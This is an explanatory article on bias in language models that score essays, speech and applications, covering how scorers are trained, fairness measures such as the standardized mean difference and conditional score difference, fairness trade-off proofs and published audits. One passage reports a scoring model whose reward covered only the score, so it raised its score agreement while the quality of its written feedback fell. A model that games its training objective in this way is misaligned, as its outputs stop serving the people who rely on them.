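# Debiasing language models used for high-stakes scoring

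## What is debiasing, and how does a language model come to score people?

Debiasing is any change to a language model, or to its data, instructions or scores, that aims to reduce unwarranted differences in how the model treats groups of people. The groups differ by a protected attribute, a trait such as race, gender or native language that should not influence the result. Researchers developed most debiasing methods on research tasks such as word analogies, and now propose them for scoring models. A scoring model turns a person's text or speech into a number or category used in a decision about that person. A testing company might use one to grade essays or recorded speech, an employer to rank job applications, and a lender to sort loan files.

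A score is high-stakes when a person stands to gain or lose something substantial by it: admission to a university, graduation, a job, credit. Exam companies have thought about such scores for longer than most. Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017), mainly at ETS, the organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL admission tests, start *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* from the construct, the knowledge or skill that a score is meant to measure. They accept the advantage that people whose native language uses the Roman alphabet have on an English test, because it bears on the construct. A gap caused by the test-taker's gender would be a construct-irrelevant difference, the kind that debiasing aims to remove.

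### How a language model represents text

A language model works on numbers, so it represents a word or a whole text as a list of numbers called an embedding. Training gives similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts, so "doctor" ends up closer to "nurse" than to "gravel". The early word embeddings of the 2010s gave each word one fixed list. BERT, a Google model, computes a word's embedding using the words on both sides of it, so "bank" gets different numbers in "river bank" and "bank loan".

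Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the language model BERT in two stages. In pretraining, it learned to fill in hidden words across a very large body of ordinary, unlabelled text. They then fine-tuned it by training it further on examples of one particular task, which required just one extra output layer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude also begin with pretraining, but they learn to predict the next word.

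### One essay, from text to score

Machine scoring of essays is much older than BERT. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, trace it to Project Essay Grade in 1966, which used word count, sentence length and punctuation to predict the score a human rater would give. Newer systems represent the essay very differently but still aim to predict the human score.

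*Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a current scorer called DualBERT in enough detail to follow one essay through it. Suppose a rater has given the essay a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

1. The program rescales the human rating to run from 0 to 1: (4 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.6.
2. One BERT model turns each sentence into an embedding, and a larger one processes the words of the whole essay. Further layers condense both results into a single embedding of the essay.
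3. An output layer weights and adds up the numbers in that embedding and squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose it produces 0.68.
4. During training, the program takes the squared error, (0.68 − 0.6)² = 0.0064, and adjusts the model's weights to make the average of such errors smaller.
5. For a new essay, which has no human rating, the program reverses the rescaling and rounds. An output of 0.68 becomes 4.4, and the student receives a 4.

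Predicting a quantity in this way is called regression. A classification layer would instead assign a probability to each of the six score levels and choose the most likely one. The same design can score job applications if it uses two categories, "interview" and "reject". Choi and colleagues trained on about a thousand rated essays per essay question, which is a fairly small dataset for machine learning.

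Developers then compare the model's scores with human ratings on essays that they kept out of training. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that received score i from the human and j from the model, Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated, and K is the number of score levels. On a six-point scale, the penalty is 1/25 when the scores differ by one point, 4/25 when they differ by two, and 1 when the model gives a 1 in place of a 6. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Li and colleagues cite 0.70 as the preferred level for agreement between machine and human.

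Fine-tuned models exceed that standard. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) reports agreement of 0.78 to 0.80 for these models on ASAP 2.0, a collection of essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. Agreement between two human raters on the same collection is 0.745.

A model can agree with human ratings better than human raters agree with each other. Uto (2026) explains why in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* Each rating is a true score plus some random error, and the model is often compared with the average of two ratings, in which part of the error cancels out. When two raters are compared with each other, neither rating has been averaged. On the original ASAP essays, Uto calculates that a model that predicted the true scores perfectly would have an average quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of about 0.93, and a model as error-prone as one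 human rater would average about 0.81. A standard fine-tuned BERT reached 0.75.

Uto defines the "true score" as the average score that the whole population of raters would give. A prejudice that all raters share is therefore part of the true score, and a model with the best attainable QWK would reproduce it in full.

### The chatbot that is simply asked to grade

A school can also ask a general chatbot to score essays without training it for the task. Rangel and Davalos tested 22 models this way, telling each to act as an expert essay rater. They gave it the official scoring guide and the essay, and required a whole-number score from 1 to 6 with a short reason. The best of the 18 models with freely downloadable weights reached a QWK of 0.604 on 1,000 essays. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748, about the level of agreement between two human raters, but it was tested on only 50 essays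 and the uncertainty range was 0.59 to 0.85.

Results also vary by setting. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three leading chatbots mark 761 pieces of psychology coursework from three British universities. The best QWK was 0.616 at Cambridge and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan, and every model marked the weakest work too high and the strongest too low.

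For debiasing, where the two kinds of system get their scoring standards matters more than their difference in accuracy. A trained scorer learns its standard from a specific set of ratings, which its developer can inspect and change. A chatbot that wasn't trained on those ratings gets its standard from pretraining and later tuning for conversation, and the school that uses it controls neither. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (Plasencia-Calaña, 2025) found gaps between groups in the scores from both kinds of system, so the chatbot can't be assumed to be neutral.

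### Where bias enters

The simplest source of bias is a shortage of examples. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 training essays come from English learners. The model then has very little data for predicting which of their unusual phrasings a rater would penalise. Madnani and colleagues cite several studies in which scoring models performed differently for people with different native languages or with disabilities.

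Human ratings can be biased too. If raters mark down a dialect in essays that are supposed to test argument, a model trained on their scores will learn to do the same. Plasencia-Calaña looked for signs of this in PERSUADE 2.0, a collection of more than 25,000 American school essays that also records each writer's gender, race, family income and similar traits. He tried to predict the human scores from those traits alone, without the essays. For an essay question about phones and driving, the predictions were no better than chance, with a QWK of 0.003. For one about seeking multiple opinions, the QWK was 0.81. Plasencia-Calaña interprets the high figure as a sign of very high bias, but it doesn't prove bias, since unequal schooling could also produce real differences in the writing. Whatever the cause, a model trained on those ratings could match them well just by detecting the writer's traits.

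Pretraining gives a model associations before it sees any ratings. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe an English–German text collection in which the masculine word for "engineer" was 75 times as common as the feminine one. A model that ranks applicants for an engineering job starts from embeddings shaped by text like that, and might rank an application lower because it mentions captaining a women's football team. Removing the applicant's name would not be enough to prevent this. Corsi and colleagues cite evidence that models can infer gender, race and first language from the writing itself.

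The training objective is the least obvious source of bias. Squared error is averaged over all essays, so a group that wrote 2 percent of them has only about 2 percent of the weight, and the model can score that group badly with little effect on the average. The objective also favors any shortcut that lowers the error. Rangel and Davalos scored essays by word count alone, with cut-offs set on 100 human-scored essays, and reached a QWK of 0.688, higher than any of the 18 downloadable chatbots and just below the 0.70 threshold. Madnani and colleagues grant that length is some evidence of fluency, but object to a model that relies on it predominantly. Such a model would score a short, well-argued essay below a padded one.

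The same mechanism appears in an experiment on written feedback rather than bias. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Score Prediction*, trained a model to comment on an essay and then score it, but rewarded only the score. On one essay question, the model's QWK rose from 0.05 to above 0.83. The quality of its comments, which another model graded against a checklist, rose briefly from 0.64 to 0.70 and then fell to 0.43. The training objective included nothing to preserve the quality of the comments, just as the usual objective includes nothing to preserve equal treatment.

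### Systems built only to match the past

A scoring system "not designed with fairness in mind" is one its developers optimized only to match past ratings or decisions. In hiring and lending, the target is what a manager or loan officer once decided. In essay scoring, it is the score a human rater gave, and the field came to judge systems by how closely they match it. Jin and colleagues note that QWK, which measures this agreement, was the only measure used in the 2012 competition that produced the original ASAP essays, still a standard test for new methods. Those essays came with no information about the writers' backgrounds, so anyone who built and tested a scorer on them alone could not check for group differences. When Madnani and colleagues wanted to demonstrate software for comparing scores across groups, they had to make up native languages for the students.

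Large testing programmes are a partial exception. Madnani and colleagues describe professional guidelines that call for checks across groups before anyone uses a scoring model for admission or employment. These checks can reveal a problem in a finished system, but they do not change what the system was trained to do.

### Where debiasing began, and where it can act

Early debiasing work dealt with word associations and pronouns rather than high-stakes decisions about people. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) examined gender in word embeddings by having them complete analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y". The resulting pairs included midwife/doctor and registered nurse/physician. The paper proposed editing the embeddings to reduce the bias. By 2018 researchers had moved on to pronoun resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Systems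 of the time tended to fail on sentences that contradicted gender stereotypes, such as "The doctor phoned the secretary because she had lost the file and wanted him to send a copy", where "she" is the doctor.

That sentence has a right answer, which anyone can check without consulting past human judgments. An essay's only answer key is its human ratings, which may themselves be biased. This is the main reason to doubt that success on the early tasks carries over to scoring. Recent comparisons do little to resolve this doubt. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested eight debiasing methods on multiple-choice questions and conversations, but none of its tests had a model score a person's work.

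The methods differ most usefully by the point at which they intervene.

| Point of intervention | What changes | Example in essay scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The essays and ratings from which the model learns | Counterfactual data augmentation: adding copies of essays with "he" and "she" swapped |
| Training objective | The quantity that training minimizes | Adversarial training: a penalty whenever a second network can predict the writer's gender from the embedding |
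| Model internals | The embeddings inside a trained model | Concept erasure: removing the part of the embedding that reveals native language |
| Instructions | The text that accompanies the essay | Telling a chatbot to disregard the writer's background |
| Finished scores | The number, after the model has produced it | Post-processing: moving a cut-off or shifting some scores |

Some of these steps are already routine for other purposes. Choi and colleagues, for instance, stretch their model's finished scores because it tends to give 0.95 to 0.99 to essays that deserve a full 1. They do this to raise agreement with the human ratings, without using the writers' group membership.

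A company that trains its own scorer can intervene at any point listed in the table. A school or employer that rents access to a chatbot usually can't change its training or embeddings, only the instructions it receives and the finished scores.

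## How can anyone tell whether a score is biased?

A developer who changes a model to reduce bias has to measure the bias before and after to know whether the change worked. Several measures exist, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### A gap is not yet bias

*The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) analysed a large test of spoken English that human raters had scored from 1 to 4. Native speakers of German averaged 3.35 and native speakers of Japanese 2.29. This raw gap doesn't by itself show whether the scores are biased. The German speakers who took the test may have spoken better English, or raters may have marked down Japanese accents that didn't make anyone harder to understand, in which case part of the gap is bias.

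Madnani and colleagues call for a review of the model whenever a gap between groups' scores is large enough to have practical consequences. They don't treat the gap as proof of unfairness, because unequal schooling can produce real differences in skill. Reviewers might find, for example, that the model leaves out part of what the test is meant to measure. A speech scorer that measures how people talk but ignores what they say will underrate a group whose strength is in the content.

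These measures cannot detect some kinds of unfairness. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 14* (2026) lists four views of fairness in the testing profession's standards: equitable treatment of test-takers, access to the construct, absence of measurement bias, and valid interpretation and use of scores. A test-taker with a broken headset, for example, lacks proper access to the construct. Both human and machine will give her a low score, so comparing their scores will not reveal the problem.

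### Comparing the model with human raters

Most checks on a scoring model start from two numbers for each response, the model's score M and the human rating H. The standardized mean difference (SMD) for a group g is

SMD(g) = average over group g of [ (M − M̄) / σ_M − (H − H̄) / σ_H ]

where M̄ and H̄ are the averages over all test-takers, and σ_M and σ_H are the standard deviations. Each score becomes a number of standard deviations above or below the average. The SMD is negative when the model places a group lower than the human raters did. Loukina and colleagues follow the field's guidelines in treating any value beyond 0.1 in either direction as a warning that calls for a closer look. For all test-takers together, the usual limit is 0.15, according to Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated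 Scores*.

The SMD mixes several questions together, so Loukina and colleagues propose three measures that separate them. Each measure uses the R² of a regression. A regression predicts one quantity from others, and R² is the share of that quantity's variation that the prediction accounts for.

- **Overall score accuracy (OSA)** is the R² from predicting the squared error, (M − H)², from group membership. It is above zero if the model is less accurate for some groups.
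- **Overall score difference (OSD)** is the R² from predicting the plain error, M − H, from group membership. It is above zero if the model scores some groups higher or lower than human raters do.
- **Conditional score difference (CSD)** is R²(M − H from H and group) minus R²(M − H from H alone). It is above zero if the model's error depends on group among people with the same human rating.

The ideal value for all three measures is zero, even for the one called "accuracy". A CSD of .06 means that group membership explains an additional 6 percent of the variation in the model's errors after accounting for the human rating. *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for Madnani and colleagues' open-source RSMTool, now includes all three measures. The software also computes the SMD formula above, under a different name. This formula replaced an older version that was very sensitive to how each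 group's scores were distributed.

Exam companies have long asked a similar question about single test tasks. A task shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally proficient people from different groups get systematically different scores on it. With X for the score on the task, θ for proficiency and G for group, a task is free of DIF when

E(X | θ, G) = E(X | θ)

which means that once proficiency is known, group membership doesn't change the expected score. Nobody can observe proficiency directly, so analysts estimate it, usually from the test as a whole. One common method, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, sorts people into bands by total score and compares the groups within each band. Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias*, instead used a statistical model of how proficiency produces scores, and applied it to a BERT-based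 speech scorer. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for bias in a task. A speaking task might draw more heavily than the others on vocabulary, for instance. If one group has a larger vocabulary, the task will show DIF even though vocabulary belongs to the construct.

### A scorer that ignores group and still fails

Loukina and colleagues tested these measures on 26,710 spoken responses from 4,452 people, 742 for each of six native languages: Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Each person answered six questions, with 45 seconds or a minute for each. The groups were the same size, so bias could not come from having too few examples for one language. The researchers trained their models on three quarters of the responses and tested them on the rest.

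They began with four artificial scorers whose fairness they knew in advance. One gave random scores. Two added random noise to the human rating, one a little and the other more. These three had no information about native language. The fourth used only the test-taker's home country and the country where the test took place, not the speech.

| Simulated scorer | Correlation with human rating | SMD, German | SMD, Japanese | OSA | OSD | CSD |
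|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | −0.78 | 0.63 | .020 | .189 | n.s. |
| Human rating, little noise | 0.97 | −0.02 | 0.02 | n.s. | .012 | n.s. |
| Human rating, more noise | 0.83 | −0.13 | 0.11 | .003 | .058 | n.s. |
| Country only | 0.44 | 0.93 | −0.70 | .011 | .002 | .207 |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

The noisier scorer is almost perfect and does not use native language, yet it crosses the 0.1 warning level for two groups. It appears to underrate German speakers and overrate Japanese speakers.

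The scorer's errors differ between German and Japanese speakers because the two groups differ in ability. An imperfect scorer pulls scores toward the average, so it scores the most able people too low and the least able too high. Human raters gave 41 percent of the German speakers' responses a 4, and 63 percent of the Japanese speakers' responses a 1 or 2.

The size of the effect can be calculated from the random scorer's results. The random scorer gives all groups about the same average, so its SMD of −0.78 for German speakers means that human raters placed them 0.78 standard deviations above the overall average. A blind scorer that has a correlation of r with the human ratings will place them only r × 0.78 standard deviations above it, so its SMD will be (r − 1) × 0.78. This is −0.13 for r = 0.83 and −0.02 for r = 0.97, as in the table. A blind scorer with a correlation of 0.83 will therefore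 cross the warning level for any group whose average human rating is more than about 0.6 standard deviations from the overall average.

To confirm the explanation, Loukina and colleagues selected 2,700 of the test responses so that all six groups had the same distribution of human ratings. The differences disappeared for the three blind scorers but remained for the country-only scorer.

The overall score difference (OSD) has the opposite flaw: it misses the bias in the country-only scorer. That scorer gives each person roughly the average score for people from the same place, so its errors cancel out within each group. Its OSD is only .002, which makes it look fairer than a near-copy of the human ratings. Only the conditional score difference flagged the country-only scorer without also flagging any of the other three.

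### Three real models

The researchers then compared three versions of an actual speech scorer. It was an older type of model than the BERT models, a regression that combined 77 measured features of pronunciation, fluency, grammar and vocabulary. The first version, the baseline, used all 77 features. For the second, they trained a separate model for each native language. For the third, they looked for features that differed between language groups even among people with the same human rating, and dropped every feature for which native language explained more than 3 percent of the variation. This left 34 features.

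| Version | Correlation with human rating | OSA | OSD | CSD | OSD, equal distributions | CSD, equal distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 features | .71 | .002 | .017 | .062 | .112 | .112 |
| One model per language | .72 | .003 | n.s. | .135 | .222 | .223 |
| 34 features | .67 | .004 | .045 | .030 | .054 | .055 |

Dropping features cut the conditional difference from .062 to .030, but it also raised the overall difference from .017 to .045 and lowered the correlation with human ratings from .71 to .67. A developer who looked only at the overall difference would conclude that the change had made the model less fair.

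The baseline's low overall difference came partly from two errors that cancelled out, so that conclusion would be wrong. By the arithmetic above, a blind scorer with a correlation of .71 would have an SMD of about −0.23 for German speakers and 0.18 for Japanese speakers. The baseline's actual values were 0.08 and −0.26. Something in its features was raising German speakers' scores and lowering Japanese speakers' scores. For the German speakers, this roughly offset the pull toward the average. Removing the features weakened this effect, so it offset less of the pull. When the groups had equal score distributions, so that the pull affected them all alike, dropping features halved both the overall and the conditional difference.

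The baseline model scored Japanese speakers 0.33 points lower than Spanish speakers with the same human rating, and German speakers 0.16 points higher. That is substantial on a four-point scale. Some of the difference may arise because the human raters also judged the content of the answers, which none of the model's 77 features measured.

The version with one model per native language has the best correlation and no significant overall difference, but its conditional difference is more than twice the baseline's. It keeps each group's average in line with the human ratings by using native language to set the score, so two people who gave equally good answers could get different scores because one grew up speaking Japanese.

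Loukina and colleagues think the choice of measure depends on how the scores are used. Equal accuracy might matter most if nobody compares scores across countries. For a high-stakes international test, they consider a model with a conditional difference unacceptable. The measures also point to different repairs. The almost perfect blind scorer needs better accuracy at the ends of the scale, and looking for a problem specific to German speech would be wasted effort. Litman, Zhang and colleagues (2021) later applied the same three measures to essay scorers in *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage* and found that different types of model had different biases.

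### Accept or reject: why the criteria conflict

Hiring, lending and admission decisions are usually yes or no, and machine-learning researchers have defined fairness for such decisions. Here, Ŷ = 1 means the system accepts a person, Y = 1 means the person is truly qualified, and A and B are two groups.

- **Demographic parity:** P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B). Both groups have the same acceptance rate.
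- **Equalized odds:** P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, B), for y = 0 and y = 1. Qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in both groups, and so do unqualified people.
- **Predictive parity:** P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, B). An acceptance is equally good evidence that the person is qualified, whichever group the person belongs to.

Equalized odds resembles the conditional score difference, because both compare people who have the same reference result. Demographic parity requires equal rates across groups, regardless of qualifications. Loukina and colleagues don't require it of a test, because they expect groups to differ in performance. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) finds demographic parity better suited to employment and admissions, where the law may require equal rates or an institution may want them.

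Chouldechova proved that equalized odds and predictive parity conflict whenever the groups have different proportions of qualified people and the system makes mistakes. Suppose that 100 people from each group apply for a job, and that 60 are qualified in group A and 30 in group B. In each group, a model accepts 80 percent of the qualified applicants, and 80 percent of those it accepts are qualified. The model satisfies predictive parity, but it violates equalized odds because it accepts 12 of the 40 unqualified applicants in group A and 6 of the 70 in group B.

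| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Accepted applicants who are qualified | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 70 (8.6%) |

An unqualified applicant from group A is more than three times as likely to get the job as one from group B, so the model violates equalized odds. The employer could fix that by accepting 21 of the 70 unqualified applicants from group B, or 30 percent. But then only 24 of the 45 people accepted from group B would be qualified, or 53 percent, so acceptance would be weaker evidence that someone from that group is qualified. The model also violates demographic parity, because it accepts 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. If the employer equalized the rates by accepting 60 people from group B, at least 30 of them would be unqualified.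 Demographic parity forces errors like these when the groups' qualification rates really do differ.

No cleverer model can avoid the conflict, because the quantities are tied together by arithmetic:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the proportion of qualified people in the group, PPV is the proportion of accepted people who are qualified, FNR is the proportion of qualified people rejected, and FPR is the proportion of unqualified people accepted. For group A the formula gives 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their FPRs must differ.

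Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company that makes the tool, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data they were arguing about, the recorded reoffending rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so a tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates.

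*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that express a probability. It considers three conditions: a score of 0.7 should mean a 70 percent chance of being qualified in every group, qualified people should have the same average score in every group, and so should unqualified people. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal proportions of qualified people. Even coming close to meeting all three requires coming close to one of those exceptions. The result applies to human judges as well as machines.

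Loukina and colleagues found the same two exceptions with their simulated scorers, whose differences disappeared only when scores had no error or score distributions were equal. Someone has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most for a given use, and calling a model fair means little without specifying the measure.

### Changing only the name

A counterfactual test avoids the problem of comparing different people. The tester takes one text, changes only a name or another marker of group membership, and scores both versions. For n texts, the average effect is

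D = (1/n) × Σ [ M(text i with marker B) − M(text i with marker A) ]

If deleting "women's" from the job application that mentions captaining a women's football team raises its score, the word caused the change, since nothing else differed. The test needs no human ratings or agreement on the right score. It also works on a rented chatbot, because the tester only has to submit texts. Reporting the average size of the changes, regardless of direction, is useful alongside D, since D is zero for a model that raises half the scores and lowers the other half by the same amount.

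The test covers only the markers the tester thought to change. Models can infer a writer's first language from the writing itself, so swapping "Yuki" for "Hans" leaves many clues in place. A tester can't simply rewrite an English learner's essay as a native speaker would have written it, because the rewrite might also improve the skill being scored. So although a large D is strong evidence of bias, a D of zero rules out only bias triggered by the markers that were changed.

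### When the human ratings are the problem

The SMD, OSA, OSD and CSD all use the human rating as the correct score. Equalized odds does the same if "qualified" means that a human rater gave a passing score. Suppose a test is meant to measure argument, but raters take half a point off every English learner's essay for unusual phrasing. A model that reproduces these ratings will pass, because M − H will be near zero for everyone. If a developer then removes the deduction from the model's scores, M − H becomes +0.5 for English learners and the model fails the same checks.

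Loukina and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings may contain bias but set the possibility aside for simplicity. As a precaution, the testing programme did not let any rater score the same person twice, and supervisors monitored raters using responses with known scores. These steps protect test-takers from a single harsh rater but do little about a prejudice that most raters share. Official evaluations also rely on human ratings. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, which evaluates combined human and machine scoring on the state's school tests, lists exact agreement, QWK and the SMD as its metrics.

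Random error in the ratings causes the opposite problem, by making a fair model look biased. When two raters scored the same response in the Loukina data, their ratings correlated at only .66. If a German speaker and a Japanese speaker both receive a 3, the German speaker's rating is more likely to be too low and the Japanese speaker's too high, because their groups average 3.35 and 2.29. If rater error is random and equally large in both groups, the two speakers' expected true levels differ by roughly (1 − 0.66) × (3.35 − 2.29) = 0.36 points. A model that measured the true level perfectly would therefore show a conditional difference of about that size. The baseline showed 0.49 between these two groups, so part of its apparent bias could come from noisy ratings. For the same reason, some of the features the researchers dropped may have been good measures of proficiency. This problem doesn't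 affect the simulated scorers, because the researchers built them from the ratings themselves, errors included.

Researchers at ETS have a correction for random error, called the proportional reduction in mean-squared error:

PRMSE = 1 − E[(M − T)²] / Var(T)

Analysts can estimate the bias in a score if some responses have two ratings. But Casabianca and colleagues, like Uto, define the true score T as an average over raters, so a deduction that all raters make also lowers T and doesn't show up as bias.

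To detect shared bias, a developer needs evidence from outside the ratings. One option is a later outcome Z, such as university grades or loan repayment. The score is free of predictive bias if

E(Z | M, G) = E(Z | M)

If English learners who score 3 go on to earn better grades than native speakers who score 3, the score probably underrates them. This check could expose the half-point deduction that the other measures miss. But outcome data have flaws too. Chouldechova points out that the COMPAS data record only the offences that came to light, and that American police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If the police catch one group more often, the data will exaggerate its reoffending. University grades may come from teachers with the same prejudices as the raters. A lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

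The rest of the test can also be used to check the essay score for bias. If English learners do worse on a machine-scored essay than other test takers with the same multiple-choice results, the essay score shows differential item functioning (DIF) and deserves a review. This works only if the bias is confined to the essay, because a bias that affects every task also lowers the proficiency estimate used for matching.

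The most direct approach is to run the counterfactual test on the raters. Researchers can give two groups of raters the same essay under different names, or with and without a few dialect features that the scoring guide treats as irrelevant. If the two groups' scores consistently differ, the ratings themselves are biased.

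## How biased are scoring systems before anything is done?

A scoring model trained on human ratings can copy a gap in average scores between groups of students, widen it, or introduce one that the raters never had, for instance by marking down a style of English that they did not penalize. Published audits provide the strongest evidence for copying. On American school essays scored from 1 to 6, most gaps in the human ratings run from about a quarter to two thirds of a point. The best-documented trained scorer reproduces them and adds about a tenth of a point or less. Studies of first language and writing style find larger effects, but it is harder there to tell bias from real differences in quality.

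### What a trained scorer adds to the human gap

Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, fine-tuned XLNet, a model related to BERT that can process longer texts, on essays from the PERSUADE collection. On 10,356 test essays it reached a QWK of 0.864, well above the 0.745 between two human raters. They then compared XLNet's scores for students from different groups who had the same human score, such as girls and boys who got a 3. If XLNet only reproduced the human ratings, the differences between groups would be close to zero.

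| Comparison | Gap in human scores (points) | XLNet's extra difference at the same human score (standard deviations) | Extra difference that rater error alone could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls vs boys | +0.23 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Black vs White | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Hispanic vs White | −0.34 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Asian vs White | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Economically disadvantaged vs others | −0.67 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
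| English learners vs others | −0.66 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Students with disabilities vs others | −0.61 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

Kwako and Ormerod conclude that XLNet slightly magnified the gaps between girls and boys and between White and Black students. Both differences were statistically significant, while those for disadvantaged students and English learners were not. They add that earlier research on a test of spoken English also found magnified gaps.

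The last column is a rough estimate of how much of this could come from random error in the human ratings. Matching students on an imperfect rating leaves some real difference in skill between the groups, as it did for the German and Japanese speakers in the speech data. With agreement of 0.745 between single ratings, random error makes up about 15 percent of the variation in an average of two. The leftover difference is then about 15 percent of the human gap. (This treats one standard deviation as about one point, which is plausible on a six-point scale.)

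By this estimate, rater error could explain all of the extra difference for disadvantaged students and English learners, and more than half of it for girls and Black students. The pattern doesn't hold for Asian students. XLNet scored them higher than White students with the same human score, although Asian students' average human score was slightly lower. Their essays were the longest, averaging 504 words compared with 427 for White students, so XLNet may have rewarded length more than the raters did.

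Even a small difference matters at a pass mark. If a group's scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark lies at its average, lowering every score by 0.07 standard deviations moves about 3 in 100 of its members from passing to failing. Kwako and Ormerod give the example of high-school exit exams, where this could keep students from graduating. They also point out that the human scores may be biased, in which case XLNet could be fairer than the raters even though it differs from them.

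### Does the type of scorer matter?

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, compared nine scorers on 20,626 PERSUADE essays about 12 topics. Five of the scorers were trained on essays about the topic they would later score. The other four were trained only on different topics, as they would be if a school had just written a new essay question. Economic disadvantage was the trait most often linked to the scorers' errors. The table shows on how many of the 12 topics each measure of bias was statistically significant for economic disadvantage.

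| Scorer | Built on | Trained on | QWK | Overall accuracy (OSA) | Overall difference (OSD) | Conditional difference (CSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, full | Hand-made features | Same topic | 0.733 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| SkipFlow | Neural network | Same topic | 0.739 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| CNN-LSTM-ATT | Neural network | Same topic | 0.789 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| R2BERT | Fine-tuned BERT | Same topic | 0.777 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
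| BERT, three layers | Fine-tuned BERT | Same topic | 0.811 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| SVM, reduced | Hand-made features | Other topics | 0.744 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RankSVM | Hand-made features | Other topics | 0.579 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| PAES | Neural network and features | Other topics | 0.680 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| TDNN | Neural network and features | Other topics | 0.450 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that scorers trained on the same topic tend to be more biased. That conclusion depends heavily on SkipFlow, one of the five same-topic scorers, which accounts for all of the group's OSA findings and 10 of its 12 OSD findings. SkipFlow's average error differed by 0.31 points between disadvantaged students and others, compared with at most 0.06 for the other eight scorers.

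The conditional difference appeared in all six scorers with a neural network, on two to four topics each, but in none of the three that used only hand-made features. A neural network can pick up cues to a student's background that nobody chose as a feature. The effect was small, though. In the topics the paper tabulates, economic status explained at most 2.8 percent of the variation in errors beyond the human score, compared with 6.2 percent for native language in the 77-feature speech scorer.

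These results showed no strong trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The three-layer BERT had the highest QWK and was among the less biased scorers. For new topics, the reduced SVM was the most accurate and showed the fewest signs of bias.

*A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage* compared feature-based, neural and hybrid systems for scoring how upper elementary pupils use evidence from a text. It found that each type had its own biases, so an audit of one scorer provides little information about another. The race results cover only African American pupils, because no other group was large enough to analyse.

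### Chatbots show similar gaps without seeing the ratings

In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score about 5,200 unpublished essays from ASAP 2.0. They gave it one sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that receive each score. GPT-4o scored Black students 0.71 standard deviations lower than Asian students. The difference was 0.38 between disadvantaged students and others, 0.34 between English learners and others, and 0.08 between girls and boys.

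The human scores showed a similar pattern, and Burleigh and colleagues call the chatbot's bias minimal. GPT-4o was not trained on these ratings, so it can't have learned the gaps from them, as XLNet could have. The agreement might reflect real differences from unequal schooling, or prejudices GPT-4o shares with the raters. The audit didn't compare students with the same human score, so it can't rule out that GPT-4o widened some gaps.

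A more obvious fault of GPT-4o was that it gave too many 3s and 4s and no 6s. An audit of group averages will miss the harm this does, because an English learner whose essay deserves a 6 loses at least a point even if the average for English learners is exactly right.

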